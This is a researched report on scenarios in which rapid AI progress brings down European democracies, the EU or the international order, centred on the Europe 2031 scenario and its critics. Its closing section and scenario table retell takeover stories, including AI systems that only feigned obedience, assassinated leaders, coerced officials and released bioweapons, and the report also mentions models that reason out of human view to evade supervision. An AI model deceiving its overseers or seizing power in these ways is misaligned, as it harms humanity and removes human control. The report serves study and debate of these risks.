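# Fears that a rapid AI crisis could bring down European democracies and the international order

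## What would count as a collapse?

Since 2025, researchers, think tanks and officials have described how rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an emergency that European governments, the European Union, NATO or the wider international order would not survive in their present form. Many of these accounts are scenarios, which are coherent stories about a possible future that their writers do not claim is the most likely one. The best known, *Europe 2031*, appeared in June 2026. An AI-driven crisis is an emergency caused mainly by a fast change in what AI systems can do, who controls them or how people use them. The international order is the set of treaties, alliances, institutions and shared rules that states use to manage their relations.

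"Collapse" can refer to at least four different events, and evidence that one is likely may have little bearing on the others.

| Outcome | Observable test | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| A national government falls | The head of government leaves office before the term ends, through resignation, a lost confidence vote or removal | Defeat at a regular election |
| A democracy breaks down | The country no longer meets the minimum standard of an electoral democracy | Courts, media or parliament lose some of their independence |
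| The EU or the euro breaks up | Several members leave the EU within a few years, or a euro country converts its deposits and debts into a new currency | One member leaves, as the United Kingdom did in 2020 |
| An alliance or institution stops working | An ally under armed attack asks for help and gets none of any weight, or a body can no longer do the main job its treaty gives it | Members quarrel, or pay less than they promised |

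The thresholds for the EU and alliances are judgement calls, and others might reasonably set them lower. An institution can also stop working without closing. The World Trade Organization still exists, but its appeals court has been unable to take on new cases since December 2019, when it was left with only one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal.

### Erosion and breakdown

Of the tests for collapse, the one for democracy is the most developed. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, sorts states into four regime types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines them. In a closed autocracy, the executive faces no multiparty election. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but falls short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness of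 the vote. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and satisfactory freedom of expression and association. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

In this report, a democracy has broken down when it falls from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. If it loses ground but remains an electoral democracy, it is eroding, which V-Dem calls "backsliding". The United States has eroded by this standard. It lost its rating as a liberal democracy in 2025, after its score had fallen by 0.218 since 2023 on an index from 0 to 1. It remains an electoral democracy because its elections are largely unaffected so far.

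To exclude small fluctuations, V-Dem lists a country as an "autocratizer" only if yearly drops of more than 0.01 on its electoral democracy index add up to more than 0.1. At the end of 2025 the list had 44 countries, including seven EU members: Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Of the seven, only Hungary has crossed the line from democracy to autocracy. Another 21 countries are so close to that line that measurement error makes their rating uncertain, but none of them is in the EU.

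Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have already broken down. Nord and colleagues also conclude from this that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to fail than to survive. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because the list contains only declines still under way. It omits South Korea, where democracy survived a president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024, and Türkiye, where the decline ended in a stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so it is too early to know how their declines will end.

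Hungary shows that one of the four outcomes can happen without the others. According to *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026), its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023. V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Viktor Orbán, in power since 2010, stayed in office that year, and Hungary kept its seat and vote in both the EU and NATO. In April 2026 Orbán lost a regular election, which is still possible in an electoral autocracy. The Irish Times (2026) described what came next as "the daunting work of dismantling a captured state". V-Dem's latest rating describes the end of 2025, before the election, so it doesn't show whether Hungary is a democracy again.

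More often, a government falls and the democracy survives. French prime ministers lost confidence votes in December 2024 and September 2025, and V-Dem still rates France a liberal democracy, though only narrowly. A scenario in which an AI crisis brings down a government would need to go much further to show the end of a democracy.

### Sudden emergency, fast transition, slow decline

Scenarios also differ in speed. A sudden AI emergency unfolds over days to months. For example, an AI-run cyberattack might take down payment systems, or a foreign government might order its companies to cut off European customers. Ministers have to respond with the laws and staff they already have. A fast transition takes a few years, roughly one parliamentary term. In that time, companies might hand much of their office work to AI, and tax receipts might drop before any government has rewritten its budget.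 Slow decline lasts a decade or more, as Europe's economies and armies fall behind those of states that make better use of AI. It never requires an emergency response, but it can leave a state weaker when a sudden shock arrives.

Countries that slid towards autocracy over the last 25 years typically took about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year drop, five through military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, through its president's seizure of power. These cases suggest that a scenario in which an AI emergency ends a European democracy within months needs someone to act as a coup leader does. A scenario about a fast transition can rely on slower and more familiar methods.

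### What a European crisis would meet first

National law comes first in a crisis, because the EU treaties leave national security to each state and the European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) calls member states "the primary actors in civil protection, preparedness and crisis response". Emergency powers, which let an executive act in a crisis without the usual consent or limits, vary widely between countries. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances demand when a grave and immediate threat interrupts the working of the state. Germany's parliament can declare a state of defence only by a two-thirds majority, and only if the country is under armed attack or about to be. Belgium's constitution forbids its own suspension. In the same AI emergency, the French president could therefore gain very wide powers while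 the Belgian prime minister could be limited to ordinary law.

The EU cannot declare a state of emergency in a member state, and it commands no army or police force. It can make law, lend money and coordinate. How quickly it does so depends largely on the voting rule in the Council, where national ministers decide. The Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* gives the default as a qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ministers use this rule for about 80% of the Council's legislative work. Unanimity applies to foreign and security policy, enlargement, the EU's revenue and long-term budget, and the harmonisation of indirect taxes, among other fields. Any state can veto a decision in these fields, although an abstention does not block it. Several measures that governments might want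 in an AI emergency, such as sanctions on a foreign state or new common revenue, require unanimity.

Under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission proposes a measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, so no single state can veto it and the European Parliament has no vote (Mańko, 2025, *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*). The first paragraph of the Article allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", for example during supply shortages, notably of energy. The second allows EU financial help for a state in difficulties because of a natural disaster or exceptional events beyond its control.

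The Council has used Article 122 freely in recent years. Just Security, an American online law journal, counts seventeen regulations adopted under it after 2020. One of them set up Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a scheme of up to €150 billion in defence loans, which the Council adopted in May 2025, ten weeks after the Commission proposed it. Another concerned the frozen assets of the Russian central bank. Since 2022, the EU had renewed the freeze by a unanimous vote every six months, but on 12 December 2025 the Council switched to Article 122, which requires only a qualified majority, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, explains that a single dissenting state, such as Hungary, could otherwise have ended the freeze, and with it a plan to use the money to back a loan to Ukraine. Unanimity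 is therefore a weaker obstacle than the treaty text suggests, provided that the Council can present the matter as an economic emergency.

Lawyers disagree about how far that goes, and Mańko sets out their positions. The Council's legal service holds that measures under the first paragraph must be economic, temporary and a response to something urgent. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, would also allow non-economic measures that have significant economic consequences. A study for Parliament's constitutional committee notes that the first paragraph does not mention emergencies, and that the Council has already used it to create two permanent frameworks, one for emergency support and one for medical supplies in a health crisis.

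Parliament objects to its own exclusion. Its legal affairs committee considered Article 122 the wrong basis for SAFE and favoured going to court, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Parliament sued the Council on 20 August 2025, in a case that Finabel (2026), a cooperation body of European armies, lists as C-560/25.

We can only guess how an AI emergency would fit. A sudden loss of AI services that companies depend on looks like a supply difficulty, and a state whose revenue had collapsed might qualify for loans under the second paragraph. Limits on AI-generated political content would be much harder to justify, even on the Commission lawyer's broad reading.

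The solidarity clause, Article 222 of the same treaty, obliges the EU and its members to act jointly when a state suffers a terrorist attack or "a natural or man-made disaster". That wording could plausibly cover a blackout caused by an AI system, but it fits an economic slump or a constitutional crisis badly. A separate mutual-assistance clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, covers armed aggression.

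A state that invokes the solidarity clause can trigger the Council's crisis arrangements, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency can also start them alone. The Council of the European Union's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* describes their core as an informal round table of member states, EU institutions and experts, supported by shared reports and a web platform. In full mode, the round table prepares proposals, and the Council or the heads of government decide on them. The arrangements can start quickly, but they add no legal powers. France, which held the presidency in February 2022, activated full mode three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. None of the activations on the Council's list concerns an AI emergency. The closest began in April 2024, when Belgium used the information-sharing mode against foreign interference in the European elections,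 after heads of government had warned of disinformation, including disinformation spread using AI.

In its Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the European Commission described EU crisis management as "mostly reactive" and its tools as fragmented. The strategy sets out 30 actions, including a joint risk assessment, a crisis dashboard for decision-makers, regular exercises, and guidelines to help households manage on their own for at least 72 hours. A new crisis coordination hub is to support the departments in charge without taking over their responsibilities. The Commission says the strategy covers all hazards, which would include AI, but the main text never mentions AI by name. The closest reference is to "emerging disruptive technologies", one item on a list of topics for cooperation with NATO.

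NATO's guarantee, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, treats an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally must then take whatever action it considers necessary, which need not be military. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger it. If AI agents of uncertain origin disabled a country's power grid, the allies, who decide by consensus, would all have to agree that an armed attack had taken place, and probably on who was behind it, before they could invoke the article.

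### Why the fear spread in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run these models, and the industry often measures it in gigawatts of power. Inference means running a trained model to do work. It also needs compute, so a country that relies on AI needs lasting access to data centres, its own or somebody else's. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Suppliers can't then switch it off, and once criminals have a copy, governments can't recall it.

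The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that writes AI scenarios, cites estimates that the compute used to train frontier AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these amount to a 12- to 15-fold gain in effective capability per year, though the centre stresses that such trends are observations and could stall. It also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months over the six years to early 2025. Faster improvement leaves governments less time to notice a failure and respond to it.

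The quarrel between Europe and the United States made this a political fear as well as a technical one. According to the Centre for Future Generations, American companies attracted €59.1 billion of the world's €84.7 billion in private AI investment in 2023, so Europe was likely to depend on American suppliers for the best models. In 2025, Washington raised tariffs on its allies, briefly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence, and pressed a claim to Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally. European officials who had taken American technology and protection for granted now had to ask what would happen if they lost both in the same crisis.

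## What happens in the Europe 2031 scenario, and does its argument hold?

In *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), the EU comes to rely on American AI and the US government then rations access to it. By March 2031, European leaders have one source of leverage left and cannot agree on how to use it. The story came out on 11 June 2026, a week after the European Commission presented its "tech sovereignty" package, and runs to about 18,000 words, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. It follows two fictional friends, Caroline Dubois and Christian Vogt. Dubois works in the Commission's trade department and writes warnings that nobody acts on. Vogt runs an AI company in San Francisco and texts her about how much faster things move there.

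### Who wrote it and what they claim for it

*Europe 2031* has seven authors. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants to prepare Europe for advanced AI. Stan van Baarsen and Michiel Bakker helped write the Dutch national AI plan, and Bakker is also a researcher at Google DeepMind. Philip Fox works at the KIRA Center, an AI think tank in Berlin. Lily Stelling researches AI governance at Oxford, and Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital firm and advises the German government. The writer Tom Chivers turned their draft into a story. The scenario takes its format from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, but the two projects are not affiliated.

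According to Europe 2031's *About* page (2026), the authors did most of the work in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. Arq paid for limited costs such as the website and translation. Arq began as the advanced AI programme of the Centre for Future Generations, whose board turned it into a separate foundation under Max Reddel. The centre's announcement, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, describes Arq as financially and operationally independent. Neither page lists Arq's donors.

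The statement about industry money covers the project, but some authors work in the industry. Bakker works for Google, and Dada is an investor. Europe 2031's first recommendation would bring American cloud companies, including Google, a lot of new business in Europe. These ties don't show bias, and all seven authors wrote in a personal capacity. The June version of the FAQ also thanked an anonymous contributor "who deserves more credit than we can publicly give them", but a later version omits that line.

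Europe 2031 says that its storyline is "not meant to be a prediction" and that the exact dates don't matter. It asks readers to accept only that this kind of future is plausible enough to take very seriously. On her blog dadalogue, Dada calls the project "disciplined imagination". The scenario is also meant to change policy. Juijn told Science|Business that the aim was to "wake up the European continent".

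Two of them had put more weight on European-built AI a year earlier. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), for which Juijn was corresponding author, set out a blueprint for a large public research lab. By June 2026, Juijn advised assuming that Europe had, by default, lost the competition to build frontier language models.

### Where the reporting stops

The chapters from January 2025 to June 2026 retell real events, and only the private lives of Caroline and Christian are invented. Speculation starts with the August 2026 chapter, and from then on fictional companies replace real ones. Atlas is the leading AI developer in the United States, Helios in Europe and Zimo in China.

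In its factual chapters, Europe 2031 argues that European officials repeatedly misjudged AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, officials took it as proof that catching up would not need much compute. They announced a €200 billion investment fund that consisted largely of existing money and hoped-for private investment. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and no company or government in the EU was among the first to get access.

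The scenario's account of EU funding has independent support. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026) describes repackaging existing money as a habit of EU policy, citing €1 billion in AI funding calls that the Commission advertised in April 2026 and that came mainly from two existing programmes. The scenario's portrayal of officials is easier to dispute. In *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026), Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe calls it unfair, saying that Commission staff may not be engineers but understand the technology well. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface told Schaefer that the story had a point, because European policy debate had been too quick to dismiss competition in frontier AI.

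### From ransomware to ultimatum

In August 2026, technical advisers to the French president and the German chancellor want to suspend almost every rule that slows down data centre construction, but political advisers warn that voters would punish it. The leaders choose a more popular plan and present it at a summit in September. Its main measure, a Digital Sovereignty Regulation, requires critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. Some authorities switch early, which sets up the first disaster, provided that European products are still clearly worse than American ones at that point.

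In June 2027 Zimo publishes an open-weight model that can hack as well as Mythos. Criminals use it to lock universities, hospitals and regional governments out of their own systems. Organisations that bought only European software suffer most, because Helios is worse than Atlas at cyberdefence. Even those with American contracts get the best defensive models two to six months after American customers do. The United States and China then both restrict open-weight releases of frontier models. For all this to happen, attackers must gain more from the new model than defenders do, and Beijing must restrict open releases even though they help Chinese companies win users abroad. The restrictions take away the only capable models that no supplier can switch off, which affects everything that follows in the scenario.

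By May 2028, demand for AI chips exceeds what factories can produce. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it also sells older machines to China. Washington demands that the Dutch government stop these sales and the servicing of machines already in China. The European Commission backs the Dutch, but several member states fear American retaliation, and Japan and South Korea decline to help. Washington then threatens to invoke the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made anywhere with American technology, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return. This part of the plot depends on the Dutch yielding to a threat that would also hurt American chip supplies if Washington carried it out.

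That summer a new generation of models stops reasoning in text that people can read, which makes them much more capable and much harder to supervise. American companies reorganise around them within months, while European ones often take years, partly because works councils and dismissal rules slow them down. Some European employees let software agents do their work and go for long walks. The American economy grows by 3.8% and the European one by 1.6%. A gap that large requires AI to raise output soon after companies adopt it, and American companies to adopt it much faster than European ones.

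In April 2029, with computing capacity still short, Washington issues the Frontier Inference Services Rule. Close allies, including the Netherlands, keep unrestricted access, while China, Russia and Iran get none. Most of Europe is in a middle group of about 100 countries that together may use no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. European customers alone use nearly that much, so their allocation falls by about half. The rule works as a means of pressure only if American companies can sell the freed capacity elsewhere and European customers have no good substitute. In the story, the shortage is so severe that the companies lose nothing. Helios is almost two years behind, and most companies cannot use Chinese models for compliance reasons.

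The EU then turns to its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that allows trade and investment countermeasures against a state that uses economic pressure on the EU or its members. After four months the Commission concludes that the American rule is coercion. It proposes, among other things, to suspend the AI companies' intellectual property rights in Europe and to screen or block American takeovers, but the vote falls short of a qualified majority. Poland and the Baltic states worry about Russia, the Netherlands and Ireland cite transatlantic relations, and Italy abstains. The scenario assumes that enough governments value American goodwill more than restored access, which is easier to believe of the Netherlands, which never lost access, than of countries that did.

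The economic crisis comes in 2030. AI systems now learn on the job, European firms stop creating new posts, and Atlas tries to buy Germany's largest carmaker and turn it into a robot producer. Berlin blocks the sale, but Washington puts very high tariffs on European cars and Berlin then accepts a thinly disguised version of the deal. Welfare costs rise while corporate tax receipts fall. French borrowing costs climb, rating agencies downgrade Italy, Spain and Greece, and savers move their money out of Italian and Greek banks. Chinese state-backed funds offer loans to southern Europe. All this assumes that lost jobs and profits hit public budgets faster than governments can adapt, and that the European Central Bank runs out of credible ways to calm the markets.

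By March 2031 the White House fears that a drifting Europe will let China have ASML's best machines. It demands a controlling vote over the company, offers investment and small yearly payments to European citizens, and threatens to cut off American AI altogether. China responds with threats over rare earths and robots. Six European leaders fly to Washington with three bad options:

- They can sign, which makes Europe an American protectorate in all but name and may cost it Chinese supplies.
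- They can side with China, which might ease the debt crisis but would hand Beijing the most advanced chip technology and provoke Washington.
- They can refuse both and risk losing American AI and Chinese industrial goods at the same time.

The ultimatum has force only if the United States can do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI. Juijn and colleagues write that the United States can, because it has secured enough machines and maintenance know-how through its partners in Taiwan.

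The plot stops before the leaders decide, although Schaefer retells it as if the EU had given in. An epilogue set in 2034 finds Caroline in New Mexico, angry at everyone, after a near-war over Taiwan and riots in Spain. By the previous section's four tests for collapse, the story is milder than its reputation. No democracy becomes an autocracy, no member state leaves the EU, and the euro still exists when the plot stops, though only just. By then, however, Europe can no longer refuse a demand from a stronger power.

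### The five recommendations

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) closes with what the authors want Europe to do:

1. Bring tens of gigawatts of AI compute onto European soil, partly with American companies, on terms that keep it under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI.
2. Build a small coalition of middle powers, which are states with real economic or technological weight other than the United States and China. Candidates include Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.
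3. Let companies dismiss workers more easily, as Denmark does, and support those workers with income and retraining.
4. Expand Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI, and screen foreign takeovers.
5. Offer voters a positive vision of what AI can do for society.

Most critics share the worry about dependence, and events soon gave it some support. Schaefer reports that two days after publication, the US government demanded that Anthropic withhold its newest model from foreigners, a kind of restriction the story had placed in 2029. The critics dispute the premises that make losing access ruinous, and they disagree with the first recommendation.

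### Would AI spread fast enough?

The most thorough critique comes from Frederike Kaltheuner, a writer on European technology policy, who goes through the scenario premise by premise. She first questions the premise that AI will match or exceed the industrial revolution within years. Fast invention is not enough, she objects, because companies and public services also have to adopt the technology at the same pace. She calls this a bet and contrasts it with "AI as normal technology", a thesis of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly, unevenly and with friction. For example, a model might be able to do a junior lawyer's research on the day of its release, but the law firm still has to find out where the model makes mistakes, decide who is liable for them and change how it trains its staff.

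Kaltheuner's further claim that the scenario needs AI to spread without friction is overstated. Its European chapters include plenty of friction, from works councils to a bank employee who secretly copies files to his own laptop because his employer restricts the best model. The plot needs American companies to adopt AI faster than European ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, American companies would be slow as well. The growth gap of 2028 would be smaller or come later, and by 2029 fewer European companies would have built their operations around frontier models so completely that losing half their allocation endangered them. Europe would still depend on American suppliers, but it would have more time to address that.

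### Would the lead last?

Kaltheuner's second premise is about the gap between the best models and those just behind them. She cites an average gap of three to four months, as measured by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2023 and 2024 the gap was as much as one to two years. Her example of a close follower is GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that scores within a few points of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models on many benchmarks. The scenario's factual chapters describe a larger gap, with DeepSeek's latest model at least six months behind the American frontier in June 2026.

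Either figure is shorter than the delays in the plot, where Zimo needs 14 months to match Mythos and Helios stays about 18 months behind until early 2028. A shorter lag would make the ransomware wave more plausible, because criminals would get Mythos-level tools sooner and defenders would have less time to patch their systems. But it would make the rationing of 2029 much less frightening, because a European company that lost its American supplier could switch to an open-weight model only a few months older.

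The scenario avoids this second effect through the American and Chinese bans, which Kaltheuner regards as a plot device. She points out that open-weight models are central to China's strategy for spreading its technology around the world, so a ban would undermine it. The ransomware wave does give both governments a motive, and Beijing might well put domestic control above foreign market share. But nobody can recall weights that are already public, so a ban would deprive Europe of good models only if new models then improved so fast that the existing ones soon became useless.

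Juijn and colleagues assume that AI progress speeds up, and this is their best answer to the Epoch figure, because a lag measured in months would then understate the difference in ability. They write that eighteen months was one generation of models in 2023 but is many by 2028. In the scenario, progress speeds up because AI does AI research. By late 2028, American developers improve their algorithms more than twice as fast as human researchers could alone, while Helios, which has far less compute, gains almost nothing from the same method. The Epoch average may also miss models that a developer holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It also compares benchmark scores, which Kaltheuner herself considers a poor guide to economic usefulness.

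Open-weight models also need hardware. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, so even with free access to excellent models, it might lack the chips to run them for everyone. The short lag therefore weakens the case that Europe needs American models more than it weakens the case that Europe needs more compute of some kind.

### Who would earn the money?

Two more of Kaltheuner's premises are economic. The scenario assumes that frontier models make their owners and host country very rich, and that countries using the models gain more than they pay for them. So far, she notes, the developers have together lost tens of billions building frontier models, though some, including Anthropic, have recently reached profitability milestones. If several companies sell models of nearly equal quality, or if open-weight models become good enough for most work, buyers will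 choose on price. Prices would then fall towards the cost of computing, and the profit would go to chipmakers and cloud companies. Europe could buy access to a frontier model cheaply and would not need to trade anything for it. ASML, which supplies the chipmakers, would presumably gain in value.

Narayanan describes another possibility in a newer essay that Kaltheuner cites. AI companies could anticipate the price war and sell "digital workers" that become so embedded in a customer's routines that they are too expensive to remove. Europe could then pay high prices for years, and the scenario's first recommendation would bring that about sooner.

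Max von Thun, another critic, thinks that Europe could use access to its market as leverage. He cites a calculation that AI developers confined to the American market would have to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers. But that calculation assumes the loss of every foreign market, and a European ban would close only one. A reader of his essay adds that the threat is strong only if AI companies earn most of their money from subscriptions and have capacity to spare. If compute is scarce and they can earn more by selling it to American businesses, as Juijn and colleagues assume for 2029, losing Europe costs them little.

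Much therefore depends on whether compute stays scarce. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) puts worldwide capacity at around 370 gigawatts in 2031, more than ten times the level at the start of 2026, and in the scenario demand still exceeds it. If investors lose confidence before then, data centres could stand half empty and American companies would compete for European customers. Kaltheuner points out that the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank have all warned of a market correction. She doesn't think a correction would rescue Europe, because it would hurt pensions and jobs there too, and the large American technology companies would be the most likely to survive.

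Kaltheuner's premises are more closely linked than she suggests. She treats them as independent conditions that must all hold, which would make the whole chain very unlikely. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that alone lets the leaders pull away, makes their products hard to replace, and sharply raises demand for compute. If it doesn't, most of these premises become less likely together. The reader who answered von Thun makes a similar point about strategy. If better models bring in more revenue and compute, which in turn produce better models, existing gaps widen and von Thun's plan for home-grown AI would go badly, though it could work well without that feedback loop.

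### One race or several?

In a post on a forum for effective altruists, Weiler (2026), a doctoral researcher who studies how foreign policy deals with inconclusive evidence, criticises Europe 2031 for treating international competition as inevitable and giving up on a joint effort to slow AI down. The recommendations follow easily once a reader accepts this worldview, but they also rest on assumptions that the story never states openly, for example that data centres on European soil would protect Europe from pressure even while the leading developers remain American. Weiler argues that other stories would be just as defensible, such as one in which Europe lowers its environmental and labour standards for the data centres and gains no independence.

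Von Thun opens his essay with a story of this kind. It is set in March 2031, when the AI bubble has burst and Europe is deep in debt from subsidising American data centres, many of them idle. President Vance invades Greenland, Europe retaliates, and Washington switches off its cloud services. A vivid plot can prove little, since the same method supports the opposite policy.

The sharpest criticism of the race itself comes from pmanen, a commenter on Weiler's post, who argues that a race has a single ranking, so a continent that isn't near the top looks powerless whatever its markets, industry or skilled people. The commenter finds it odd that the final chapter treats ASML, on which both rivals depend, as something for Washington to seize when it should be Europe's strongest bargaining asset. The commenter also notes that the story needs AI to be at a precise level, advanced enough to ruin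 economies that lack the best model but not so advanced that it creates an abundance in which this competition no longer matters.

Orlowski, in *Running the Wrong Race*, agrees that the EU announces more than it delivers, and that it could keep the formal right to make rules while losing the power to apply them. But he thinks AI is many technologies and therefore many contests. Europe is behind in general-purpose models but better placed in industrial AI, semiconductors and scientific research. He also objects that *Europe 2031* sets almost everything in Paris, Berlin and Brussels, the same places it criticises for failing to follow through. He would rather have groups of member states lead where they are already strong, and points to the European Space Agency, where governments choose which optional programmes to fund.

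These objections weaken the remedy more than the warning. Strength in industrial AI would do little to help a hospital whose cyberdefence runs on an American model that Washington has just restricted. But the objections do show that Europe 2031 reaches its conclusion partly by leaving out some of Europe's bargaining power. Its first recommendation also fits poorly with the plot, as both von Thun and Kaltheuner observe, because a guarantee of access from Washington is worth little if Washington rations access as soon as compute runs short. Juijn told Schaefer in its defence that Europe could at least cut the power to American data centres if they were on European soil.

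### Alarm or analysis?

Another commenter on Weiler's post defends the scenario, writing, "The fire alarm is not the same as the fire-safety report." The commenter argues that a story is meant to change minds and start a debate, and that critics should not hold it to the standard of a rigorous study. The commenter asks Weiler whether she has seen more or less discussion of European AI strategy since June.

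Weiler largely accepts that stories and studies do different jobs, and admits that it is too early to know what effect this one has had. She worries that an alarm with a policy attached can send people in the wrong direction, which she thinks is worse than not acting. Kaltheuner describes something close to this. In private meetings she has attended, she writes, the talk moved within weeks from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to American frontier models at any cost. The defence is also weaker because Europe 2031 came with a list of recommendations and a compute forecast, which readers can check like any other claims.

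Outside policy circles, reactions ranged from alarm to mockery. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* cites a Guardian report that members of the European Parliament had read the story. A parody, *Brussels 2031*, describes a continent that got AI right, with "every system assessed, every risk mitigated", and takes stock in all 24 official languages.

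Others complained about what Europe 2031 leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, told Schaefer that Europe should not copy the American model of giant data centres and highly autonomous systems, because of the consequences for safety. He also said the scenario omitted successes such as the EU's code of practice for developers of large models. In their FAQ, the authors say they deliberately left out most other risks because they believe Europe can do nothing about any of them without bargaining power. They support the code of practice and see a serious chance that AI goes badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction.

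Weiler replies that a huge construction programme with American partners might speed up the development she fears and make the leading companies even stronger. The authors' compute forecast partly answers her concern about speed. Chip factories already run close to full capacity, so a data centre in Europe would mostly replace one somewhere else. The authors concede that faster permits could bring some capacity online earlier.

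Kaltheuner thinks the largest omission is the harm that would come from acting on the scenario's premises if they turn out to be false. By her calculation, the data centres Europe 2031 proposes would use more electricity in a year than Germany does. Acting on the premises would also weaken labour protection and deepen dependence on three American cloud companies. In the epilogue, Caroline does admit that leaders who forced through her measures might have lost office to populists who then undid them, but she never considers that AI might have progressed more slowly than she expected.

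## What other paths to breakdown have scenario writers described?

In Europe 2031, the EU gets into trouble because it has no secure access to the best AI. Other writers start from emergencies such as a war over Taiwan or an AI system that kills almost everyone, and some describe institutions that cope.

The widest range of scenarios comes from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where the Arq Foundation began. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures that differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each future has two endings. A web version, *The future of AI*, gives one of the five a different plot.

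*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) presents five scenarios from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed how AI might affect national security by 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, has written what it calls "plausible tomorrows" for the Netherlands. Europe 2031 borrowed its format from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025. By contrast, *Europe in 2035* (Crist and Zabel, 2026), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes how the EU could fall apart with AI playing almost no part.

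| Scenario | Trigger | Speed | Who gains power | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover ending of AI 2027 (AI Futures Project) | An AI system finds people in its way | Hours, after three months of expansion | The AI system | Every government, along with nearly all of humanity |
| Loss of Control (Özcan and colleagues) | AI systems that only seemed obedient | One day of assassinations, then months | A successor built by the AI systems | Human government everywhere |
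| Hot War (Özcan and colleagues) | The US rejects a pause on military AI | One month, after a three-year build-up | Undecided between the US and China | Arms control and peace between nuclear powers |
| Hyperpower (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | One actor builds the first superintelligence | By 2030 | Whoever controls that system | Checks and balances, possibly for good |
| Silicon Blackmail (Özcan and colleagues) | The EU tightens rules on American AI companies | One to two years | A few American companies | The EU's ability to set its own rules |
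| Dependency scenario (Clingendael) | An American ultimatum over Chinese technology | About four years | The US and China | European control over the economy and public services |
| Europe Has Gone to Hell (Crist and Zabel) | Quarrelling member states and a Russian invasion | Nine years | Russia | NATO's guarantee, the EU, the euro and many democracies |

### AI takes control

In the takeover ending of AI 2027, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work) called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. European institutions disappear for the same reason as institutions everywhere else, and a faster voting rule in the Council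 would not have saved them.

Özcan and colleagues describe the politics of such a takeover in more detail. In their Take-off scenario, AI does most AI research by 2028, and by 2030 it runs whole organisations while people approve its recommendations. In its Loss of Control ending, bird-sized drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours in early 2032. Countries hold emergency elections, and the winners all want to build robot factories as fast as possible. The AI systems have spared some of the old leaders and control them by threatening their families. For a while, people still vote and governments still issue decisions, but the AI systems control what those decisions are. The systems have conflicting goals, so they negotiate a compromise and build a common successor to carry it out.

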